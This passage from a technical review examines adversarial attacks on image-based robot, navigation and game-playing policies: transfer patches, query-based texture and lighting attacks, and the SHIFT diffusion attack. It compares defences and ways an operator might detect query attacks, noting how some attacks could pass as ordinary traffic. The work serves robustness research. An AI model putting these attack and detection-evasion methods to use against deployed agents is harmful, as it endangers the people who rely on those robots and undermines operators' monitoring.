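In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attack vision-language-action models by transfer. They train a patch with gradients from one model, OpenVLA-7B, and make no queries to the victim. The patch covers 50×50 pixels of a 224×224 image, about 5 per cent, and can take any colours. During training it appears at random positions and angles.

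The attack tries to move the substitute's internal image features as far as possible from their clean values. Lu and colleagues justify this with a bound. Suppose that multiplying the substitute's features by a matrix A gives the victim's features, apart from a residual. If the patch changes the substitute's features by Δz and the residual by at most e, the victim's features change by at least

σ_min(A)‖Δz‖ − e,

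where σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A can shrink a vector. In their measurements, a linear map explained about 65 per cent of the variance in the victim's features. The models share a small set of directions almost perfectly, but σ_min depends on the worst direction, where A may shrink a change to nearly nothing. The bound is then negative and guarantees no effect. Even a large change in features need not alter the robot's movement.

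The results vary greatly with the victim model. The supplement to *When Robots Obey the Patch* reports tests on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. In a white-box test, the patch cut OpenVLA-7B's success rate from 76.5 to 0.5 per cent. π0 has a different architecture and training data, and its success rate fell only from 92 to 86 per cent, or to 83.5 per cent with a patch trained on video of a real robot. One competing patch left π0 at 93.5 per cent, above its rate without an attack, so differences of a point or so are probably noise.

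OpenVLA-oft, a fine-tuned variant more closely related to the substitute, was more vulnerable. It succeeded on 61.5 per cent of tasks with the standard patch trained on real video. Its success rate was 80 per cent when the patch covered 3 per cent of the image and 21 per cent when it covered 10 per cent. A patch that large may lower success partly by hiding objects the robot needs to see. In the white-box test, a patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA-7B's success rate by about 5 points.

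Lu and colleagues also tried the patch on a physical robot, which failed every attempt at three tasks, each repeated three times. If these nine runs were independent, the true failure rate could still be as low as about 72 per cent. In the supplement, they present the trial as a qualitative demonstration and explain that real robots can be harder to attack because smoothing of the arm's trajectory and slack in its mechanics partly compensate for wrong decisions.

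### Querying agents that follow directions

*AdvNav* (Li and Jiang, 2026) attacks navigation agents by querying them. The agents follow written directions through scanned buildings, and at each step they either stop or move to a neighbouring viewpoint. The attacker adds the same hazy texture to every camera frame, within a perturbation bound. It sees the probability that the agent gives each move and, at the end, how far from the goal the agent stopped.

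A texture may weaken the agent's preference for the right move without changing its choice, so the final position alone gives the search little guidance. While the agent stays on its route, AdvNav therefore scores a texture by

Σₜ [p(most likely wrong move) − p(right move)].

If the two probabilities at one step are 0.3 and 0.6, that step contributes −0.3. A texture that changes them to 0.4 and 0.5 raises the contribution to −0.1, although the agent still moves correctly. Once the agent leaves the route, the score depends on the efficiency of its path and its final distance from the goal.

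AdvNav tests ten textures per round, each with a complete navigation run. It adds the best texture to the one it has built so far and breeds new candidates from the top two. If none helps, it switches from adding textures to subtracting them, or vice versa. The limit is 20 rounds, or 200 runs, per instruction. Against HAMT, a Transformer-based agent, the attack took an average of 6.77 rounds, or about 68 runs, and under four minutes of computing.

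AdvNav made HAMT fail on 50 per cent of the instructions that it had followed correctly without an attack, compared with 19 per cent for tuned Gaussian noise. In a smaller experiment, AdvNav's rate was 48 per cent when its score combined the probabilities and the final outcome, 46 per cent with the probabilities alone and 31 per cent with the final outcome alone. An operator who returns only the chosen move would therefore withhold most of the useful feedback. SimBA was one of the strongest attacks on the torque tasks, where it could compare hundreds of versions of a single frame. Its search reached only 20 per cent when applied to the same kind of texture as AdvNav, where it had to find one texture for a whole route.

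The rates were higher against MapGPT, which uses a general-purpose vision-language model to choose each move. AdvNav reached 66 per cent when that model was Qwen3-VL and 87 per cent when it was GPT-4V. These figures are harder to interpret because MapGPT may respond differently to the same input. The 87.30 per cent for AdvNav corresponds to 55 failures out of 63, but no whole number out of 63 gives the 76.92 per cent for Gaussian noise, so the set of instructions that the agent followed correctly without an attack evidently changed between experiments. An agent that sometimes fails without an attack will probably fail at least once if an attacker can try up to 200 times. Rerunning the agent equally often on clean images would show how much of the 87 per cent is due to the texture.

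*Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that changes only the room lighting and assumes that each query returns the agent's position and heading. The attack first runs whole episodes with the light slightly brighter and slightly darker, and keeps whichever setting takes the agent further from its goal, giving more weight to later steps. It then queries the agent at every step with the light on and off, and flips the switch if that would turn the agent further away from the goal.

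In the ObjectNav task, where the agent has to find an object of a given kind, one random brightness made the SPOC navigator fail in 23 per cent of the episodes it had otherwise solved. Searching for a constant brightness raised this to 60 per cent. But four independent attempts, each with a 23 per cent chance of failure, would produce at least one failure 65 per cent of the time, so much of the search's advantage may come from repetition. The benefit of switching the light is clearer, since random switching raised the failure rate to 86 per cent and well-timed switching raised it to 96 per cent.

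### Imitation and reinforcement

The table lists how each victim learned and what the attacker obtains from it.

| Attack | Victim's training | Victim's actions | What the attacker uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | Reinforcement | Three moves | Policy outputs for chosen images |
| Painted lines | Imitation; one driver by reinforcement | Steering, acceleration, braking | Up to 1,000 drives per road scenario |
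| Transferable patch | Mostly imitation | Arm movements | Gradients of a substitute, no queries |
| AdvNav | MapGPT has no navigation training; Li and Jiang used HAMT's published weights | Next viewpoint or stop | Move probabilities and final position, up to 200 runs |
| Room lighting | SPOC by imitation; FLaRe by imitation, then reinforcement | Movement and a stop command | Position and heading, over repeated runs |

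None of these attacks requires knowing how the victim was trained, because each treats it as a function from images to actions. They also face the same difficulties as attacks on RL policies: the victim corrects its errors, the choice of loss can determine whether the attack succeeds, and gradient-free search becomes less effective as the number of parameters grows.

It is less clear whether the amount of damage carries over. An imitation-trained policy learns mainly from situations its demonstrator encountered. If an attack pushes it outside them, it may have no example of how to recover, whereas an RL policy has practised in situations its own mistakes created. Some imitation-trained policies can recover, however. Boloor and colleagues attribute their driver's ability to do so to training data in which the car started from randomly shifted positions.

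The lighting experiments offer the most direct comparison, because FLaRe is SPOC trained further with reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of otherwise successful episodes that failed. Fetch requires the agent to find and pick up an object, and RoomVisit requires it to enter every room.

| Task | SPOC, random brightness | SPOC, full attack | FLaRe, random brightness | FLaRe, full attack |
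|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNav | 23 | 96 | 12 | 53 |
| Fetch | 75 | 100 | 17 | 94 |
| RoomVisit | 24 | 71 | 15 | 75 |

Reinforcement learning seems to help against random lighting on all three tasks, but it gives no consistent protection against the full attack. FLaRe is also the better navigator. On ObjectNav, the unrounded rates for the full attack are consistent with 106 clean successes out of 200 for SPOC and 165 for FLaRe. On Fetch, SPOC's clean successes could be as few as eight. A policy that barely completes a task is easy to disturb, however it was trained. In CARLA, by contrast, the driver trained by reinforcement learning was the more vulnerable one, but competence may again be the reason, since it was also the weaker driver on unfamiliar roads. Separating the effect of training method from that of competence would require attacking both policies on episodes that each completes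 reliably without an attack.

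## Tests against defended policies

The victims in the SEBA study have no defence. In the main text, Huang and colleagues say the supplement contains results on other visual RL attacks and other hyperparameters, but they do not mention defended victims. A defence could hinder a black-box attacker by increasing the number of queries needed to find an attack, or by reducing the damage the attack does. Requiring more queries does little to stop an attacker who has a private copy of the victim.

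### How a defence changes the attacker's task

Smoothness regularisation trains a policy to give similar outputs for similar images. For a policy that outputs torques, the training loss gains a penalty of the form

κ max ‖π(s′) − π(s)‖, where the maximum runs over s′ in B(s).

B(s) is the set of permitted observations and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proposed such penalties alongside their SA-MDP analysis, and SA-DQN applies one to DQN agents. In the linear policy from the mathematical analysis, halving every weight would halve the largest possible shift in torque, from 0.66 to 0.33. The attacker would still need as many queries to find the signs of the weights, unless the interface rounds the torques so coarsely that the smaller effects vanish. The policy would also react half as strongly to real changes in the scene.

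Another defence alternates between training the agent and training an attacker such as OPTIMAL against it. Because the agent keeps changing, the attacker needs further training, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* counts the extra environment steps as a drawback. WocaR-RL avoids these steps by directly estimating the worst-case value of an action. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Sun, Liu and colleagues note that two related game-theoretic methods each take more than 20 hours to train on simulated MuJoCo bodies, and they expect the training time to be prohibitive with images.

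Attacker strength is another difficulty with images. OPTIMAL was the weakest of the rebuilt attackers on the five-task test bed, and an agent trained against a weak attacker may learn little about strong ones. SEBA's generator would be a stronger attacker to train against. But if each round took 160,000 environment steps, ten rounds would take 1.6 million, about three times what Kostrikov and colleagues used to train a DrQ agent.

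A generative model can also clean the image before it reaches the policy. DMBP uses a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into an image in small steps, to reconstruct the true frame from the altered one and the recent history. DP-DQN combines a diffusion model with a policy trained to assume the worst about which true state produced the frame. Cleaning could increase the number of queries an attack needs and reduce the damage it does. If the model erases a small trial change, the torques stay the same and the query gives SimBA no useful information.

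The last defence of this kind adds fresh random noise to every image. Suppose the defender of the linear policy adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8 grey levels to each colour value. The torque then varies between queries with a standard deviation of about 0.0046, while changing one colour value by 8 levels shifts it by only 0.00003. To detect that shift at two standard errors, the attacker needs about 169,000 pairs of queries, one with the change and one without. A random pattern over the whole frame typically shifts the torque by 0.0046, so eight pairs are enough. The finished attack shifts the torque by 0.66, so the noise barely affects it.

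Noise might also interfere with SEBA because, as with randomly sampled actions, the shadow critic could learn that only the torque matters. In the one-pixel example, hidden noise η makes the torque a = 2(s′ + η). Q = 1 − a still predicts every reward exactly, but the critic that the generator needs, Q = 1 − 2s′, is wrong by 2η. An attacker could respond by leaving the action out of the critic's inputs. Huang and colleagues tested neither the noise nor this response.

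The table gives the effects that these arguments predict for an attacker with query access.

| Defence | Queries needed to find an attack | Damage from a finished attack |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | About the same, unless the interface rounds the outputs | Lower |
| Training against a learned attacker | About the same | Lower, if the training attacker is strong |
| Cleaning with a generative model | More | Lower for changes that the model can remove |
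| Random noise on the input | More, especially for one-pixel methods | Almost the same |
| Detecting near-identical queries | More time or more accounts | The same |

### An attack that changes what the image shows

Recent defences do well against attacks that limit the size of the perturbation. Sun, Liu and colleagues argue that this is largely because such attacks hardly change what an image means. In their example from a driving simulator, PGD noise of up to 15 grey levels is plainly visible, but the image still shows pedestrians on the crossing. A model that has learned what streets look like can remove the noise.

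The SHIFT attack replaces the frame with a plausible frame of a different situation. The attacher first records play in the clean environment and trains a diffusion model to predict the next frame from the last four frames and actions. An autoencoder is trained on the same kind of clean data to compress and rebuild ordinary frames. It rebuilds unusual frames badly, so its error measures how realistic a frame is. Neither network depends on the victim, but each environment needs its own diffusion model.

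To attack, SHIFT starts from noise and produces a frame in five denoising steps. At each step it does the following:

1. Work out which frame the diffusion model would produce from the current one.
2. Change the current frame in the direction that lowers Q(s, π(s̃)), the value in the true state s of the action that the victim would take on seeing the frame s̃.
3. Apply one denoising step, guided by the history.
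4. Adjust the result to reduce the autoencoder's error.

The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O uses the true history, so the altered frame stays close to reality except for a decisive detail, such as a missing pedestrian. SHIFT-I uses the frames the victim has already seen, including the altered ones, to build an imaginary sequence of events. For example, the altered frames may show the car past a crossing that it has not yet reached.

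SHIFT needs white-box access. Sun, Liu and colleagues give the attacker the victim's policy, its Q-function, every defence in use and the true state at each step. They call the attack "policy-agnostic" because the diffusion model works with any victim, but step 2 takes a gradient through the specific victim. Estimating that gradient by finite differences at all five denoising steps would take 70,560 queries per greyscale frame.

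The main victims are DQN agents that take single greyscale frames as input and choose from a list of actions. They play four Atari games and the shooting game Doom, or drive in the simulator AirSim. Besides SA-DQN, DMBP and DP-DQN, the defended agents include WocaR-DQN, which trains with worst-case values, and CAR-DQN, which trains on the largest error in the value estimates rather than the average error. Each cell gives the mean scores over ten runs, first under SHIFT-O and then under SHIFT-I, with an attack on every frame.

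| Agent | Pong (clean 21) | Freeway (clean 34.1) | Doom (clean 75.4) | AirSim (clean 40.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | −21 / −21 | 1.2 / 12.2 | −354 / −318 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | −375 / −337 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21 / −21 | 20.2 / 20.2 | −300 / −310 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −21 | 10.2 / 15.0 | −335 / −336 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −21 | 21.8 / 10.6 | −116 / −303 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
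| DMBP | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | −185 / −302 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

In the other two Atari games, no defended agent kept more than 20 of 680 points in BankHeist or 1,100 of 13,500 in RoadRunner. The exception is Freeway, where SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN kept more than half of the clean score under both versions. The clean scores are those of the undefended agent. A defended agent may score less even without an attack, so the defence itself may account for part of the apparent damage.

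When attacks are limited to the quarter of frames where the actions' Q-values differ most, SHIFT-O leaves DMBP close to its clean scores in Freeway (31.0) and Doom (65.4), but with −9.8 in Pong. SHIFT-I still lowers the Doom score to −256. However, it keeps showing imaginary frames between attacks so that the sequence stays consistent, though without steering them towards bad actions. The victim therefore sees false frames more than a quarter of the time.

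The evidence for the argument about meaning comes mainly from attacks on DP-DQN in Freeway. DP-DQN scored 29.0 under both PGD and PA-AD at 15/255, compared with 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. PGD changed 3 per cent of the agent's actions, compared with 51 per cent for SHIFT-I. But PGD may instead have failed because it ignored the denoiser and so optimised noise that the denoiser then removed. Sun, Liu and colleagues do not state whether PGD and PA-AD took their gradients through the denoiser. Running PGD with and without those gradients would distinguish between the two explanations.

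SHIFT also has no perturbation bound, and erasing a pedestrian changes some pixels by far more than 8 levels, so its success does not show that these defences fail against an attacker limited to 8/255. SHIFT takes about 0.2 seconds to produce a frame. Sun, Liu and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but a robot that acts 20 times a second would take four steps in that time.

### Ordinary image changes and shared weaknesses

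An attacker can harm some defended agents without gradients or queries. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, changed the image's brightness and contrast, or blurred, rotated or shifted it. These changes, which do not depend on the victim, defeated agents trained to withstand bounded perturbations. Sun, Liu and colleagues repeated the tests on two Atari games.

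| Change | Pong: DQN | Pong: SA-DQN | Pong: DMBP | Freeway: DQN | Freeway: SA-DQN | Freeway: DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
| Small shift | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

In Pong, the smoothness penalty helps against changes in brightness and contrast but hardly against the others. In Freeway, SA-DQN scores lower than the undefended agent after a rotation or a shift. The penalty is meant to protect against pixel changes within a set bound, and moving a white ball on a dark background by one pixel changes the values at its edge by much more than any bound used in training.

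DMBP performs far better, even when its diffusion model was trained only on clean frames. After further training on rotated and shifted frames, it still scored 20 in Pong with the image rotated by 3 degrees. Sun, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ball keeping its position relative to the paddles when the image rotates, which lets the model recover the original scene.

DrQ-SAC policies train on randomly shifted images, so a small shift would probably do them little harm, but rotation, blur or a change in contrast might hurt them. Testing these changes on the five torque tasks would take little compute because it requires no attacker training.

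Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, argues that policies trained on different tasks share weaknesses. If so, an attacker could find a harmful perturbation direction in one task and apply it in another, without training in the victim's environment. Huang and colleagues class both of Korkmaz's studies as limited to Atari, which has discrete actions. No one has tested whether a perturbation that makes a walker fall also disrupts a reaching arm.

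### Defended policies with continuous actions

Sun, Liu and colleagues ran one experiment with continuous actions, using a PPO victim in a highway-driving simulator. Without an attack, the victim's return was 23.3 undefended and 22.5 with the DMBP defense. MAD reduced these returns to 2.7 and 16.8, SHIFT-O to 2.0 and 4.4, and SHIFT-I to 0.8 and 2.5. The description of the experiment leaves unclear whether the victim's input was images or a list of positions and speeds.

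*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of defended torque policies with image inputs. It attacks four variants of Dreamer, an agent that keeps a compressed memory of what it has seen and trains on futures it predicts. The tasks include four of the five in the SEBA test bed, all but Cheetah Run. Average scores without an attack ranged from 859 to 943 out of 1,000 over ten DeepMind Control Suite tasks.

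They defended the agents with JPEG compression, a median filter or Gaussian noise, and measured recovery as

(defended return − attacked return) / (clean return − attacked return).

A value of 1 means that the defence restores the clean return, and a negative value means that it lowers the return further. By this measure, DMBP scored about 0.68 on the highway against MAD but only 0.11 against SHIFT-O.

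JPEG compression and the median filter recovered the most return when the attacker ignored them, but much of this benefit disappeared when the attacker optimised through them. Gaussian noise recovered little in either case and sometimes lowered the return further, which fits the linear example, where noise barely weakens a finished attack. The defences helped most when a robot arm had to slide a plate and least when a cart had to balance a pole, perhaps because smoothing blurs the thin pole.

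All these attacks on filtered images were white-box, but the comparison is also relevant to black-box attacks. A transfer attack computed on an unfiltered substitute resembles the attack that ignores the filter. SimBA and SEBA query the whole system, including the filter, so their searches automatically account for it. The lower recovery is therefore the better guide to how well these filters would work against SimBA and SEBA.

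The Dreamer agents' memory by itself gave them some protection. Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested an attack that makes the current frame conflict with the agent's prediction, and averaged the scores on four tasks over several perturbation bounds. The agents kept 51 to 61 per cent of the maximum score when the attack altered every frame, and 93 to 96 per cent when it altered every fourth frame. At 1,000 queries a second, SimBA could alter only every eighth frame of a robot that acts 20 times a second.

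In the same study, Zhang, Tan and colleagues also ran a black-box test without defences. They computed perturbations on one Dreamer variant and applied them to the others on Reacher Easy, with bounds from 0 to 0.16. Averaged over that range, the victims scored about 24 per cent of the maximum under perturbations from the most effective substitute, and about 45 per cent under those from the original Dreamer. Perturbations can therefore transfer between image-based policies with continuous actions, which earlier transfer experiments had left uncertain. But the variants share most of their design, and most of the range lies far above 8/255, or about 0.03.

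Other work on robust visual control addresses accidental disturbances instead of deliberate attacks. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) tests controllers on images with a type of corruption drawn at random at each step. A policy that withstands random corruption may still fail when an attacker chooses the most harmful corruption.

None of these studies runs a black-box attack on a defended, image-based policy with continuous actions. The table shows how close each comes.

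| Test | Images | Continuous actions | Defence | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEBA on the five torque tasks | Yes | Yes | None | Black-box |
| Transfer between Dreamer variants | Yes | Yes | None | Black-box |
| Dreamer with image filters | Yes | Yes | Filters or noise | White-box |
| SHIFT on highway driving | Unclear | Yes | DMBP | White-box |
| Blur, rotation and shifts on Atari | Yes | No | SA-DQN, DMBP | Black-box |

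A first experiment could retrain SEBA against DrQ-SAC victims trained with a smoothness penalty and against victims behind a median filter. Reporting the clean return, the attacked return and the number of queries for each defence would show whether it reduces the damage or only makes the attack need more queries.

### What the queries give away

An operator who runs the policy as an online service can also watch for attacks in progress. The service stores a compact fingerprint of each recent image and raises an alarm when one client sends many nearly identical images. SimBA sends 400 versions of the same frame, and at a bound of 8/255 no two differ by more than 16 levels in any colour value.

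A robot can send nearly identical images when no attack is under way. For example, a reaching arm may stay at its target for hundreds of steps. The request rate is a clearer sign of an attack, because a normal client sends one image per decision. If the operator allows only 20 images a second, SimBA takes 20 seconds to attack each frame.

The same limit would only slow SEBA down. Its 800,000 training queries would take about 11 hours and could look like 800 ordinary episodes of 1,000 steps. Most queries show a new moment in a simulated run, so a search for near-identical images may find little. If the attacker reuses stored frames while training the generator, it submits new versions of old images, possibly hours apart. The operator needs a long query history to catch these, but storing all 800,000 frames uncompressed would take only about 17 gigabytes.

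The operator could look for other signs during training. As the attack improves, more of the images show the robot lying on the floor. In addition, four fifths of the queries come from the world model's decoder, which may leave traces that real frames lack. SEBA's discriminator may not remove these traces, because in imagined steps both the altered and the unaltered frames may come from the decoder. An autoencoder trained on real frames, like the one in SHIFT, might detect the traces.

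The operator does not see the attacker's queries if the attacker trains on a private copy, and Zhao and colleagues' passive attacker sends none. Once SEBA's generator is in place, the victim receives one image per decision, as it would without an attack, so any detector has to rely on the images or the robot's behaviour.

*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) proposes a detector for adversarial observations. It measures how sharply the cross-entropy between the policy's action probabilities and a target action curves around the current image. A policy that outputs a single torque vector has no such probabilities, so the detector would need a different loss.

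In Freeway, Sun, Liu and colleagues tested two simpler detectors that raise an alarm when consecutive frames differ more than they do in clean play. Both caught PGD and PA-AD at 15/255 but missed them at 1/255, and both missed SHIFT and the one-degree rotation. SEBA's bound of 8/255 lies between the two levels, and its discriminator pushes its frames to look clean, so these results do not show whether such a detector would catch it.
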